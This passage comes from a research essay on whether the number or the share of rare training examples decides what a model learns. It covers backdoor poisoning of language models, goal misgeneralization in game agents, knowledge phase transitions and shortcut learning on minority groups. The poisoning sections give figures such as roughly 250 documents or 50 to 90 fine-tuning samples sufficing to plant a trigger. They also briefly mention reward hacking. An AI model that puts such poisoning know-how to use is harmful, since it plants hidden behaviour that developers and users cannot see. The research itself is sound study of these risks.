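The runs at half and double the data separate the effect of corpus size from that of model size, since the two increase together in the other runs. For the 600-million-parameter model, the amount of clean text varied by a factor of four, while the critical count stayed between 100 and 250. The count therefore grew at most 2.5-fold, so the slope a is at most 0.66. This rules out a constant critical fraction (a = 1) but not a critical count that grows as the square root of corpus size (a = 0.5). Over the full range from 6 to 260 billion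 tokens, the same reasoning gives a slope of at most 0.24, but only if model size has no effect.

Measurements taken during training give finer evidence than a comparison of three counts of poisoned documents. Two models that have completed the same proportion of their training have seen about the same number of poisoned documents but different amounts of clean text. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models, and with 500 poisoned documents, their ranges across random seeds overlapped.

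A second experiment used a different backdoor, in which the model switches from English to German after the trigger. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%. After the same number of poisoned samples, the backdoor had similar success rates across runs, although the runs with lower shares had included far more clean text by then.

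### Percentages and model size in earlier work

Earlier researchers usually stated the amount of training data an attacker controls as a percentage. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker 0.1% of the data, which would be a billion tokens in a corpus of a trillion. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters, all on the same 100 billion tokens. Because the corpus size was fixed, each percentage corresponded to a single number of poisoned tokens, so their results cannot show whether the number or the percentage matters.

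Zhang and colleagues introduced the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues reused. They found it clearly effective when 0.001% of the data was poisoned, but not at 0.0001%, the next lower rate they tried. In 100 billion tokens, those rates correspond to 1 million and 100,000 poisoned tokens. Souly and colleagues' threshold falls between these counts, since 100 documents (about 168,000 tokens) failed and 250 documents (about 420,000 tokens) succeeded. The comparison is rough, because Zhang and colleagues built their documents differently and tested the models after further training as chat assistants. But a developer who applied the 0.001% rate to 260 billion tokens would expect an attacker to need 2.6 million poisoned tokens, about six times the 420,000 that were enough for Souly and colleagues.

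Some earlier work counted poisoned samples. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), the attack needed at least 100 in one setting, and misclassification rose from 71.6% with 200 samples to 77.6% with 400. Larger models were also easier to poison, and the misclassification rate at 3 billion parameters was more than twice the rate at 770 million. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) also reports that larger models were more susceptible on average across several model families, although larger versions of Gemma 2 were probably less susceptible. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of model size for only one of their four attacks.

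If larger models are easier to poison, the number of poisoned documents needed may stay constant from 600 million to 13 billion parameters partly because this effect cancels the dilution from larger training sets. That makes no difference to an attacker, since developers do train larger models on more text, but it matters for whether the number or the fraction determines what a model learns. Comparisons that hold the model fixed should therefore carry more weight on that question, and the widest of these come from fine-tuning.

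### A hundredfold range in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. When they raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the trigger's success rate still depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples.

The most precise counts are for GPT-3.5-turbo, which was fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface to answer in German after a trigger. The training sets had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, and in all three the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. The least favourable case for the number hypothesis is a true critical count of 50 in the smallest set and 90 in the largest. The slope of log critical count against log set size would then be ln(90/50)/ln(100), or about 0.13. A constant fraction would have required 5,000 poisoned samples in the largest set instead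 of 90. Each example appeared once, so the number of exposures equalled the number of samples, which favours a constant count. There were also few repeat runs, and most counts at 100,000 examples rest on a single run.

The researchers then searched for a formula that relates the success rate to the number of poisoned samples, k, and the size of the dataset, n. Their method, symbolic regression, tries out combinations of arithmetic operations and keeps simple ones that fit. For GPT-3.5-turbo it produced

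success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k).

Without poisoned samples, the success rate is 2/n, which is close to zero. Each additional sample then reduces the logarithm of the success rate to 90% of its previous size, bringing the rate closer to one. Solving for k gives

k = ln[ln(n/2) / ln(1/success rate)] / ln(1/0.9).

The critical count therefore grows as log log n. At a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 32 samples for n = 1,000 and 37 for n = 100,000. Both are below the 50 to 90 needed in the experiments. Rounding of the base may explain the difference, since 0.95 instead of 0.9 would give 65 and 76. The ratio between the two counts is 1.17 whatever the base, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.03.

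Therefore, only the shape of the formula is usable, and even that is uncertain. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data or to the permitted operations can lead to a different equation. Over a hundredfold range, log log n is hard to distinguish from a constant or a small power of n. Their formula for the Pythia runs does not contain n.

### What does change the count

The learning rate had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 training examples, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 20 poisoned samples at the highest learning rate and 90 at one-sixteenth of that rate. This is a 4.5-fold increase, whereas a hundredfold change in dataset size changed the number needed by at most 1.8-fold. In the two-feature model of gradient training, the required number of exposures is inversely proportional to the learning rate. This gives the right direction but a 16-fold increase, which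 is larger than the one observed.

In the Pythia runs, poisoned samples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and the model needed more of them when the percentage was higher. This fits the suspicion that the model needs a certain number of updates on poisoned data, rather than a certain number of poisoned samples. In another test, four updates on fully poisoned batches, about 4,100 samples in total, were enough for a high success rate.

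In the same test, the researchers also varied the amount of clean text used in training before the poisoned batches. They started from checkpoints after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, with the same learning rate for each. Four poisoned batches were enough at all three checkpoints.

Order mattered more in fine-tuning. With Llama, spreading the poisoned samples evenly worked best. Placing them all at the end worked with 100 samples but not with 20. Fewer were needed after 1,000 harmless examples than after 10,000, so the amount of clean data did affect the critical count in this arrangement. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. Poisoning at the end became much less effective when the learning rate fell during the run, as expected with smaller updates.

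Poisoning at the start mostly failed because later clean training gradually removed the backdoor. After 100,000 clean examples, the success rate was close to zero. In Pythia, it fell more slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean training, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned samples had been distributed. A critical count measured at the end of training therefore reflects some forgetting, and it will be higher if all the rare examples come first.

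### Theories that predict a fraction

Several theoretical papers from 2026 measure poisoning as a fraction of the training data. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear classifiers trained with an averaged loss and an L2 penalty. With squared loss, the classifier's response to the trigger is roughly proportional to the poisoned fraction when that fraction is small.

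In logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, the fraction of poisoned examples limits how much weight a trigger can gain. Suppose k of N training examples are poisoned, and let u be the weight on a trigger that is either present or absent. The penalty pulls u towards zero with force λu. Only the poisoned examples push the other way, with a total force of at most k/N, so u can be no larger than k/(λN). With λ = 0.001, a weight of 5 requires at least 0.5% of the data to be poisoned, which is 50 examples among 10,000 or 500 among 100,000. Adding clean examples lowers this limit by reducing the poisoned examples' share of the averaged loss, just as adding majority examples reduces the share of counterexamples.

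This result holds for a model that has reached the minimum of its penalised loss. A language model that passes through its fine-tuning data once probably stops well before that point, so the theory and the measured counts need not conflict. A developer who trained for many epochs with a strong penalty might well find that the fraction matters.

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analyze how strong a trigger must be when a given fraction of the training data is poisoned. They compare a linear classifier with a single neuron that can also learn a quadratic feature. If the poisoned fraction falls by a factor of 100, the linear classifier needs a trigger ten times as strong, but the neuron needs one only about three times as strong. They offer this as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant count of poisoned examples, but it accounts for that count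 only in part. Between the 600-million and 13-billion-parameter models, the poisoned fraction fell about 22-fold. The neuron would need a trigger about 2.2 times as strong to compensate, yet the trigger stayed the same. The analysis also assumes unlimited data, so it does not include the number of poisoned examples as a variable.

The fraction may still be the right measure for other kinds of damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that the increase in a model's perplexity on ordinary text followed a power law in the share of corrupted training tokens, with an exponent that changed with model size and training length. Each poisoned model had the same token budget as the clean one it was compared with, so at any one budget the number of corrupted tokens rose with their share. But this kind of damage is different from the success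 of a trigger, because a backdoor can be in place while ordinary performance hardly changes. For example, one poisoned Pythia model differed from the clean one by at most 0.01 in accuracy on seven standard tests.

### When clean data strengthens a trigger

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that diluting training data can make a model learn a behavior it otherwise would not. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists and asked it ordinary questions, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

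Longer training does not explain this. The same 5,000 lists still produced no German when repeated for as many steps as the large mixture took, and 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4%. With clean lists present, about 500 poisoned ones were enough for a first effect. Adding clean data therefore lowered the critical count from more than 100,000 to about 500, whereas dilution would have raised it.

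The result makes more sense if the clean lists are seen as counterexamples. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the model can learn to associate the German teacher's influence with either. If it associates the influence with the task, the influence doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, where there are no lists to continue. The clean lists contain the task without the name or the German teacher's influence. For the attacker, the name is the intended feature, the task is the shortcut, and each clean list is an example with the shortcut alone.

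Clarke and colleagues describe this with a regression model with an L2 penalty. The share of the trait that the model shows in conversation is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is the similarity of the clean task to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly the penalty resists placing the trait on the task and on the trigger. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises this to 76%, while unrelated examples (q = 0) leave it at 3%. The number of poisoned examples sets the ceiling, which is 77% for 5,000 and 25% for 500.

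Unrelated data also had no benefit in the experiments. When general instructions and answers replaced all the clean lists, the model gave no German answers. Replacing half the clean lists lowered the rate of German answers from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the replacement answers.

The formula leaves out one effect. At 500 poisoned lists, too much clean data appeared to weaken the trigger again:

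| Clean lists | Highest rate of German answers, first run | Highest rate, second run | Poisoned lists per batch, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 10% | 24% | 2.5 |
| 50,000 | 16% | 16% | 1.3 |
| 100,000 | 0% | 6% | 0.6 |
| 200,000 | 0% | 2% | 0.3 |

Every run had ten epochs, so each row had 5,000 exposures. Batch size seems to matter instead. With 100,000 clean lists, batches of 16, 32 or 64 gave 0% in every run, while batches of 256 gave up to 24%. But 1,500 poisoned lists worked among 400,000 clean ones, at fewer than one per batch on average. GPT-3.5-turbo also learned its trigger with a batch size of one. A list of numbers presumably gives a much weaker training signal than an answer in German, and updates on clean lists may erase its effect before the next poisoned list.

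### From triggers to counterexamples

Poisoned documents and counterexamples are both rare examples that train a model to behave differently from what most of its data suggest. In poisoning, ordinary documents do not contain the trigger, so they provide no gradient on a weight that is active only when the trigger is present. Counterexamples, however, appear alongside majority examples that contain the shortcut, and training on these strengthens the model's reliance on the shortcut until the model fits them well.

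Clean data can still make a trigger harder to learn by making the normal behaviour more certain. As a rough model, suppose that training on N clean examples lowers the probability of the unwanted behaviour to about 1/N. The trigger then has to contribute about ln N nats to reach even odds, which is 6.9 at N = 1,000 and 11.5 at N = 100,000. If each poisoned example contributes about the same amount, the number of poisoned examples needed rises by two thirds over this range. On log-log axes, that is a slope of 0.11 against N, just within the limit of 0.13 from GPT-3.5-turbo.

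In the two-feature model of gradient training, the slope for counterexamples was also about 0.1 when training lasted one epoch. So the reward for the shortcut does not by itself turn a count threshold into a fraction threshold, but it does when the model sometimes misreads the intended feature, as in the Bayesian calculation with imperfect detection. A model almost never misreads a trigger, because the trigger is an exact string that the attacker chose for occurring nowhere else. The closest match among the counterexample experiments is the easiest task given to Jha and colleagues' small networks, detecting the number 1, which took only ten counterexamples, far fewer than the harder features. The trigger experiments give no evidence that 250 examples would be enough to teach a model to recognise lies.

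Small amounts of data directly related to the backdoor's behaviour had a strong effect. Souly and colleagues took versions of GPT-3.5-turbo that had learned the German backdoor from 90 or 180 samples and trained them further on German questions with English answers. A hundred of these examples brought the success rate below 30%. Removing Llama's backdoor with unrelated data took up to 100,000 examples. The models and backdoors differ, so the ratio means little, but majority examples are more like the directly related data than the unrelated data. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a hidden trait almost disappeared once 25% of the data came from a teacher without it.

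A small change to the fine-tuning experiment would test counterexamples directly. A researcher could keep 100 pieces of Spanish prose and 100 of English code fixed while raising the number of majority examples from 1,000 to 100,000, again with one epoch and a constant learning rate. In a second set of runs, she would add the same amounts of unrelated text instead. If accuracy on conflict cases fell only in the first set, the drop would come from rewarding the shortcut, and the near-constant count found for triggers would not carry over to counterexamples. She should repeat the test with a feature that is harder to detect than code. Text that teaches many separate facts may behave differently, since experiments on fixed mixtures have found thresholds in the share of such text.

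## Training on a fixed mixture: reinforcement learning and pre-training

In some training runs, the designer chooses a mixture, say 98% ordinary examples and 2% counterexamples, and the training program draws from it until the run ends instead of using a fixed dataset. Longer training then increases the number of counterexamples but not their share. If only the number matters, a developer who halves the share can compensate by training twice as long. If the share itself matters, longer training will not make up for a share that is too low.

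### A coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward. An agent can therefore do equally well by looking for the coin or by running to the right.

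In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. Here the coin is the intended feature, the right-hand end is the shortcut, and a training level with the coin somewhere else is a counterexample.

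Failure rates in this game need a baseline, because an agent often touches the coin without looking for it. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the right missed a randomly placed coin in 40.87% of levels. A baseline agent missed it in 44.50%, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at surviving. A failure rate of about 40% can therefore mean that the agent ignores the coin. Langosco and colleagues also compare their agents with one for which the coin is invisible, and they count a failure only when the agent reaches the end without the coin.

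These failures became much rarer when 2% of the training levels (2,000 of 100,000) had a randomly placed coin, and higher shares reduced them further. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so the run contained at least 200,000 episodes, about 4,000 of them in levels with a moved coin. The pool size and the length of training were the same for every share, so raising the share also raised the number of counterexamples and how often the agent encountered them.

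How far the coin moves also matters. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level. In a maze game, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region around the top right corner, and the agent still used the location as a guide unless the region was quite large. Although most of those levels were counterexamples to "go to the corner", hardly any were counterexamples to "go up and to the right".

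Language models trained by reinforcement learning can fail in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every biased training question was option A. The reward was correct every time, but the model learned to choose answers by their position.

### Shares from 0.001% to 10%

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of counterexamples over four orders of magnitude. They built three maze games in which the agent is a mouse. In one, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the level ends when the mouse reaches either. In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests and can learn to collect keys for their own sake. The researchers call the counterexamples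 "distinguishing" levels because they distinguish the intended goal from the substitute.

Domain randomization, the standard method, draws new levels from the same mixture throughout training. In the corner and keys tasks, the agents pursued the wrong goal unless about 10% of the levels were counterexamples. In the dish task, about 1% was enough.

These shares correspond to large numbers of levels. The program ran 256 copies of the game in parallel and updated the agent after every 128 steps. If each copy got a new level for each update, 200 million steps used about 1.56 million levels. The 1% share in the corner game would then be roughly 15,600 counterexamples, which did not correct the agent. That is far more than the hundred or so samples from which language models learned a trigger.

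The researchers also trained agents on the dish game for up to 1.5 billion steps. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to separating the effect of the fraction of counterexamples from the effect of their number. The table gives the approximate number of counterexamples under the same assumption.

| Share of counterexamples | Number after 200 million steps | Number after 1.5 billion steps | Result |
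|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15,600 | 117,000 | intended goal by 200 million steps |
| 0.1% | 1,560 | 11,700 | wrong goal at first, intended goal with longer training |
| 0.01% | 156 | 1,170 | wrong goal throughout |

Longer training made up for the low share of counterexamples at 0.1% but not at 0.01%, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe diminishing returns from longer training at shares that low. But after 1.5 billion steps, the agent at 0.01% had seen only about 1,170 counterexamples, fewer than the 1,560 that had been too few at 0.1%. A threshold of several thousand counterexample levels would explain all three rows, so the experiment does not show that the share itself matters.

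In their theory, the threshold is a share of the training levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at some policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose average return is within ε of the best possible. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each counterexample. If counterexamples make up a share α of the levels, its average loss is at most α, so training may stop at this policy when α is no larger than ε. The theorem shows only that this can happen, since it does not model which policies an agent tends to learn. Longer training also lowers ε, and with it the critical share, so the theorem is compatible with the share mattering only because it sets how often the agent sees counterexamples.

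The critical share also depends on how prominent the shortcut is. The agent in the dish game receives the maze as a stack of grids, with one grid for the cheese and six identical ones for the dish. With only one grid for the dish, the agents were fairly robust even at small shares.

### Choosing levels by regret

By choosing levels where the policy has high regret, a developer can raise the share of counterexamples without knowing which levels they are. Regret is the best possible return on a level minus the return the policy gets. A mouse that always heads for the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so high-regret levels tend to be counterexamples for as long as the agent ignores the cheese.

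In the ideal version, called minimax regret, an adversary picks the levels where the current policy has the most regret, and training minimises the regret on those levels. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal on every level, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, whatever the share of counterexamples in the original mixture.

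The practical methods keep a buffer of 4,096 levels. They draw new levels from the original mixture, estimate the agent's regret on each, keep those with the highest regret, and train the agent on levels from the buffer. If selection makes each counterexample w times as likely to appear as an ordinary level, the effective share is

wα / (wα + 1 − α).

With α = 0.1% and w = 100, it is 9.1%. The effect resembles an importance weight, but it fades once the agent has learned the intended goal and its regret on the counterexamples falls.

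In the corner game, all the regret-based methods led to the intended goal when counterexamples had a 1% share, where domain randomization failed. The simplest method can only replay levels it has drawn. Given its settings, it would have screened about 3.1 million levels in the corner game, including only about 31 counterexamples at a share of 0.001%. A more flexible method, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of levels by moving walls or the mouse's starting point. With exact regret values, ACCEL was robust at every positive share that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, down to 0.001%. At that share, it would have drawn only about 16 counterexamples from the original mixture in the corner game. Making altered copies of them raised both the number of exposures and the effective share, so this result does not show whether the agent had lacked a sufficient number of counterexamples or a sufficient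 share. It does suggest that the agent did not need thousands of independently drawn counterexamples.

Exact regret is seldom available, because calculating it requires knowing the best possible return. The usual estimate instead uses the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. In the game with keys, the counterexamples have few chests, so the agent rarely gets a high return on them by chance, and the estimate misses the agent's regret. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomization. All these methods also need a reward that is correct on the rare levels, and a developer may not have one if they did not foresee those levels.

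### A critical share that longer training does not overcome

The clearest evidence that the fraction itself can matter comes from language-model pre-training. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed web pages with short biographies of invented people. Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and is worded differently each time it appears. The researchers tested whether a model could complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is". Guessing gives 0.44% accuracy.

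A model with 70 million parameters was trained on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies in the mixture. When biographies made up 10% to 20% of the tokens, the model recalled 0.4% of the facts. Recall rose to 0.8% at a share of 25%, 7.3% at 30%, 27.5% at 35% and 58.1% at 45%. For a model with 410 million parameters trained on a mixture with 1.28 million biographies, recall stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and reached about 80% at 40%.

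So far, a larger share also meant more exposures. The researchers therefore adjusted the length of training so that each biography appeared equally often at three shares, about 400 times by their figures. They also trained one model at the lowest share for much longer.

| Share of biographies | Training tokens | Appearances of each biography | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 billion | 400 | 87.07% |
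| 40% | 32 billion | 400 | 39.68% |
| 20% | 64 billion | 400 | 0.51% |
| 20% | 512 billion | about 3,000 | near zero |

Every row uses the same biographies, so the number of distinct examples cannot explain the differences. The number of exposures cannot explain them either, because 3,000 exposures at a share of 20% were less effective than 400 at 40%.

The time needed to reach a given accuracy shows where the change occurs. If the share only set the rate of exposure, halving it would double the number of training steps. Above a share of 40%, the number of steps did grow linearly with the inverse of the share, but below that it grew much faster. At 25%, the model needed more than twice as many steps as predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares. Even with the same facts and model, whether longer training largely makes up for dilution can therefore depend on the share.

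Recall depends on each separate fact's share of the training text, rather than on the total share of the biographies. The model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies at a total share of 20%, even after longer training in which it saw each one about 200 times. When Gu and colleagues removed 44% of the biographies and kept the total share at 20%, each remaining biography made up more of the text, and recall rose to 39.81%, although the model saw each one only about 90 times. When they removed 37.5%, recall was only 1.22%, so a small difference in frequency determined whether the model learned the biographies.

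### Limited capacity

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by the model's limited capacity to store information. Using one bit of capacity to store a fact reduces loss by about one bit each time the fact comes up. The same bit could instead improve the model's predictions of web text, where each additional bit reduces loss by less than the one before. As in a knapsack problem, the best allocation puts capacity wherever it reduces loss most. If facts are too rare, every bit reduces loss more when used for web text, so even a perfectly trained model would store none of them.

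The small model has enough capacity to store all the biographies, but that capacity is more useful for the rest of the training data. The five attributes of one person amount to about 46 bits, so 320,000 people take about 15 million bits. By an earlier estimate of two bits per parameter, the model can store about 140 million bits.

If the loss on web text falls as M^(−α), where M is the model's capacity, and the mixture contains S equally frequent facts, the critical share is proportional to

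S / M^(1+α).

Larger models therefore learn rarer facts. Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283 for the threshold frequency. They measured an exponent of 1.152. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

Forgetting might also produce a threshold, if training on web text erases a fact before the model sees it again. At a share of 20%, a given biography appears only about once in 150 updates. Doubling or halving the batch size changes this interval but not the frequency per token, and it did not change the pattern. This result and the predicted exponent favour the capacity explanation, but they don't rule out that forgetting plays a part.

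Unlike biographies, a hundred counterexamples can all teach the same rule. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The small model's threshold was near a share of 30%, where each biography appeared once in about 107 million tokens. A bit was therefore worth storing if it saved one bit of loss about every 100 million tokens. Suppose that texts average 100 tokens, that a rule for telling code from prose takes 100 bits, and that 0.01% of the texts are counterexamples. One then appears every million tokens and saves about 13 bits, so each stored bit saves one bit of loss every 7.5 million tokens. The rule is well worth storing, and would remain so until the share of counterexamples fell somewhere below 0.001%. If the intended feature takes 100,000 bits to detect, however, the critical share is between 1% and 2%.

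The capacity explanation therefore implies a critical fraction for counterexamples too, but it matters mainly when the intended feature takes a lot of capacity to represent and doesn't help the model with the rest of its data. It doesn't apply to backdoors because every poisoned document teaches the same behaviour, which takes little capacity. The networks in Qiu and colleagues' parity tasks had only two features to learn, which may be why a low share of counterexamples only delayed their learning of the intended one.

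Gu and colleagues also found thresholds for procedures, such as calculating the slope of a line between two points. These are closer to counterexamples, because every example teaches the same method, and the model solved problems it had not seen. But no shortcut competed with the method, and the control with equal exposures used only biographies. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) is closer to the question of which feature a model learns. It reports that the composition of the pre-training data determines which phases a model goes through as it learns to compare entities, including some in which it relies on heuristics.

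A high share is not always enough either. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), 70% of every batch was examples that combine two facts about people, but the ability to combine facts did not extend to people missing from those examples. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) varied the number of distinct reasoning examples while keeping their share and the total number of tokens fixed. The best share was higher when there were more distinct examples, presumably because examples from a small pool repeat too often.

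Researchers who compare shares should also check which tokens contribute to the loss. In one mixture in *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), mathematics made up half of all tokens but only 43.58% of those the training program included in the loss. In another, mathematics had a nominal share of 12.5% but made up 9.93% of the tokens included in the loss.

### Separating share from number in reinforcement learning

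None of these reinforcement-learning experiments included an equivalent of the equal-exposure control. The fraction of counterexamples might matter more for agents than for classifiers. A classifier that gets a counterexample wrong still receives the right label and a large update towards it, but an agent that runs past the coin receives no reward and so learns nothing about the coin.

Suppose the agent pursues the intended goal in a counterexample level with probability p. Training on a labelled example raises the log-odds of p by an amount proportional to 1 − p, while the simplest reinforcement-learning update raises them, on average, by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). At p = 1%, the increase from the labelled example is a hundred times as large.

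This update changes the prediction of the two-feature model of gradient training with a shortcut of twice the scale. Early in training, c (the log-odds on conflict cases) still falls by 3 for every 5 that m (the log-odds on majority examples) rises. The counterexamples outweigh the majority examples once 5q e^c exceeds 3e^(−m), where q is the counterexamples' share, which requires e^(0.4m) to exceed 0.6/q. Since m grows as the logarithm of training time, the time needed grows as q^(−2.5), as does the recovery time afterwards. A tenfold lower share therefore requires about 316 times as many steps and 32 times as many exposures to counterexamples. In supervised training, the same dilution increased the exposures by only about a third. The effect should be weaker in real agents, because their training usually includes a bonus for trying varied actions, which keeps p from becoming very small.

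The most direct test is to record how many steps agents need to adopt the intended goal at several shares. In the dish game, a researcher could try 1%, 0.5% and 0.25%. If the share only sets the rate of exposure, each halving doubles the number of steps, whereas the model above predicts that each halving multiplies it by 5.7. These shares are more practical than 0.01%. Agents at 0.1% recovered after somewhere between 200 million and 1.5 billion steps, so even under the count hypothesis, a run at 0.01% would take 2 to 15 billion.

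She should also compare repeated levels with new ones. For example, she could draw 1% of the levels from a fixed set of 100 counterexamples in one run, and generate new counterexamples for that 1% in another. The runs would have the same share of counterexamples and the same number of exposures, and would differ only in the number of distinct counterexamples. In every run, she should record how often the agent reaches the cheese in a counterexample level. If agents at different shares switch to the intended goal after about the same number of these rewarded episodes, but after very different numbers of counterexamples, a low share is harmful because it keeps the agent from finding the reward.

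## Real datasets with minority groups, and when more data does not help

In most of the experiments so far, researchers generated the inputs or placed counterexamples in the data on purpose. A real dataset contains only the counterexamples that happened to be in its sources. Researchers who study such data usually judge a model by its worst-group accuracy, and some have raised it by deleting more than 95% of the training data.

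### Waterbirds and CelebA

Two image datasets appear in most of this work. Waterbirds consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto a land or water background. The label is the type of bird, and the background matches it in 95% of the training images. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, with blond hair as the label and the person's sex as the shortcut. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, list the size of each group:

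| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| | Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| CelebA | Women without blond hair | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| | Men without blond hair | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| | Women with blond hair | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| | Men with blond hair | 1,387 | 0.9% |

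Both kinds of counterexample are rare in Waterbirds, but only one kind is rare in CelebA. Most women in CelebA are not blond, so a model gains little from assuming that a woman is blond. But 98% of the men are not blond, and the 1,387 blond men are the only counterexamples to the rule that men are not blond.

### Why larger networks did worse

Sagawa and colleagues trained models of increasing size on both datasets. For CelebA, they widened a convolutional network from 1 to 96 units. For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed pre-trained network, computed between 1 and 10,000 random features from the output, and trained a logistic regression on those features. They weighted the loss so that all four groups had equal influence.

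Larger models made fewer errors on average but more on the worst group. The narrowest CelebA network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, whereas networks large enough to fit every training image exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 random features, and models that fitted all the training data had errors of at least 42.4%. These large models labelled every minority image correctly in training, so they must have relied on details of individual images that did not carry over to new ones. Without the weights, worst-group error was high at every model size, above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds.

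A simulation with 3,000 training points reproduced the pattern. When 10% of the points were counterexamples, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of large models levelled off at around 55%. When half of the points were counterexamples, large models did better than all the small ones. Increasing model size also stopped being harmful when the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise, or made it much noisier than the intended feature. Because the total was always 3,000, the number and fraction of counterexamples changed together, so the simulation cannot separate their effects.

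The proposed explanation does distinguish the number of counterexamples from their fraction. Suppose the shortcut is easy to read and the intended feature is noisy, so that a model using the intended feature gets some training examples wrong. As in Nagarajan and colleagues' analysis, a large model can memorise whatever its rule gets wrong, but training favours small weights, and each memorised example makes them larger. A model using the shortcut has to memorise the k counterexamples, while one using the intended feature has to memorise a constant share of all N examples. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the squared size of the weights is at most a constant plus a multiple of k with the shortcut, and at least a multiple of N with the intended feature. The shortcut therefore needs smaller weights when k is a small enough fraction of N.

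Their linear setting gives a rough example. The reading of the intended feature is +1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, so it has the wrong sign in 15.9% of cases. Among 10,000 examples, the intended rule leaves about 1,590 to memorise. A shortcut with 100 counterexamples leaves 100, so the model relies on the shortcut. If the developer discards majority examples until 100 of them remain alongside the 100 counterexamples, the shortcut still leaves 100 to memorise, but the intended rule leaves about 32 of the 200, so the model relies on the intended feature instead. The Bayesian calculation with imperfect detection led to the same comparison.

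The accompanying theorem covers datasets in which at most one example in 2,001 is a counterexample. With enough spare parameters and a clear enough shortcut, the maximum-margin classifier gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong. The theorem requires at least 100 counterexamples but sets no upper limit, so even a million would not prevent this error rate in a dataset of more than two billion examples. With the same fraction of counterexamples, a linear model without spare parameters, trained with equal group weights, gets less than a quarter of the worst group wrong as the dataset grows.

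The argument depends on noise in the intended feature. In Jha and colleagues' number sequences, the intended feature was always clearly present or absent, so a network that had learned it had nothing left to memorise. That may be why dilution had so little effect there. Sagawa and colleagues also point out that a model may prefer a shortcut because it is simpler rather than less noisy, a case their analysis does not cover.

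### Discarding majority examples

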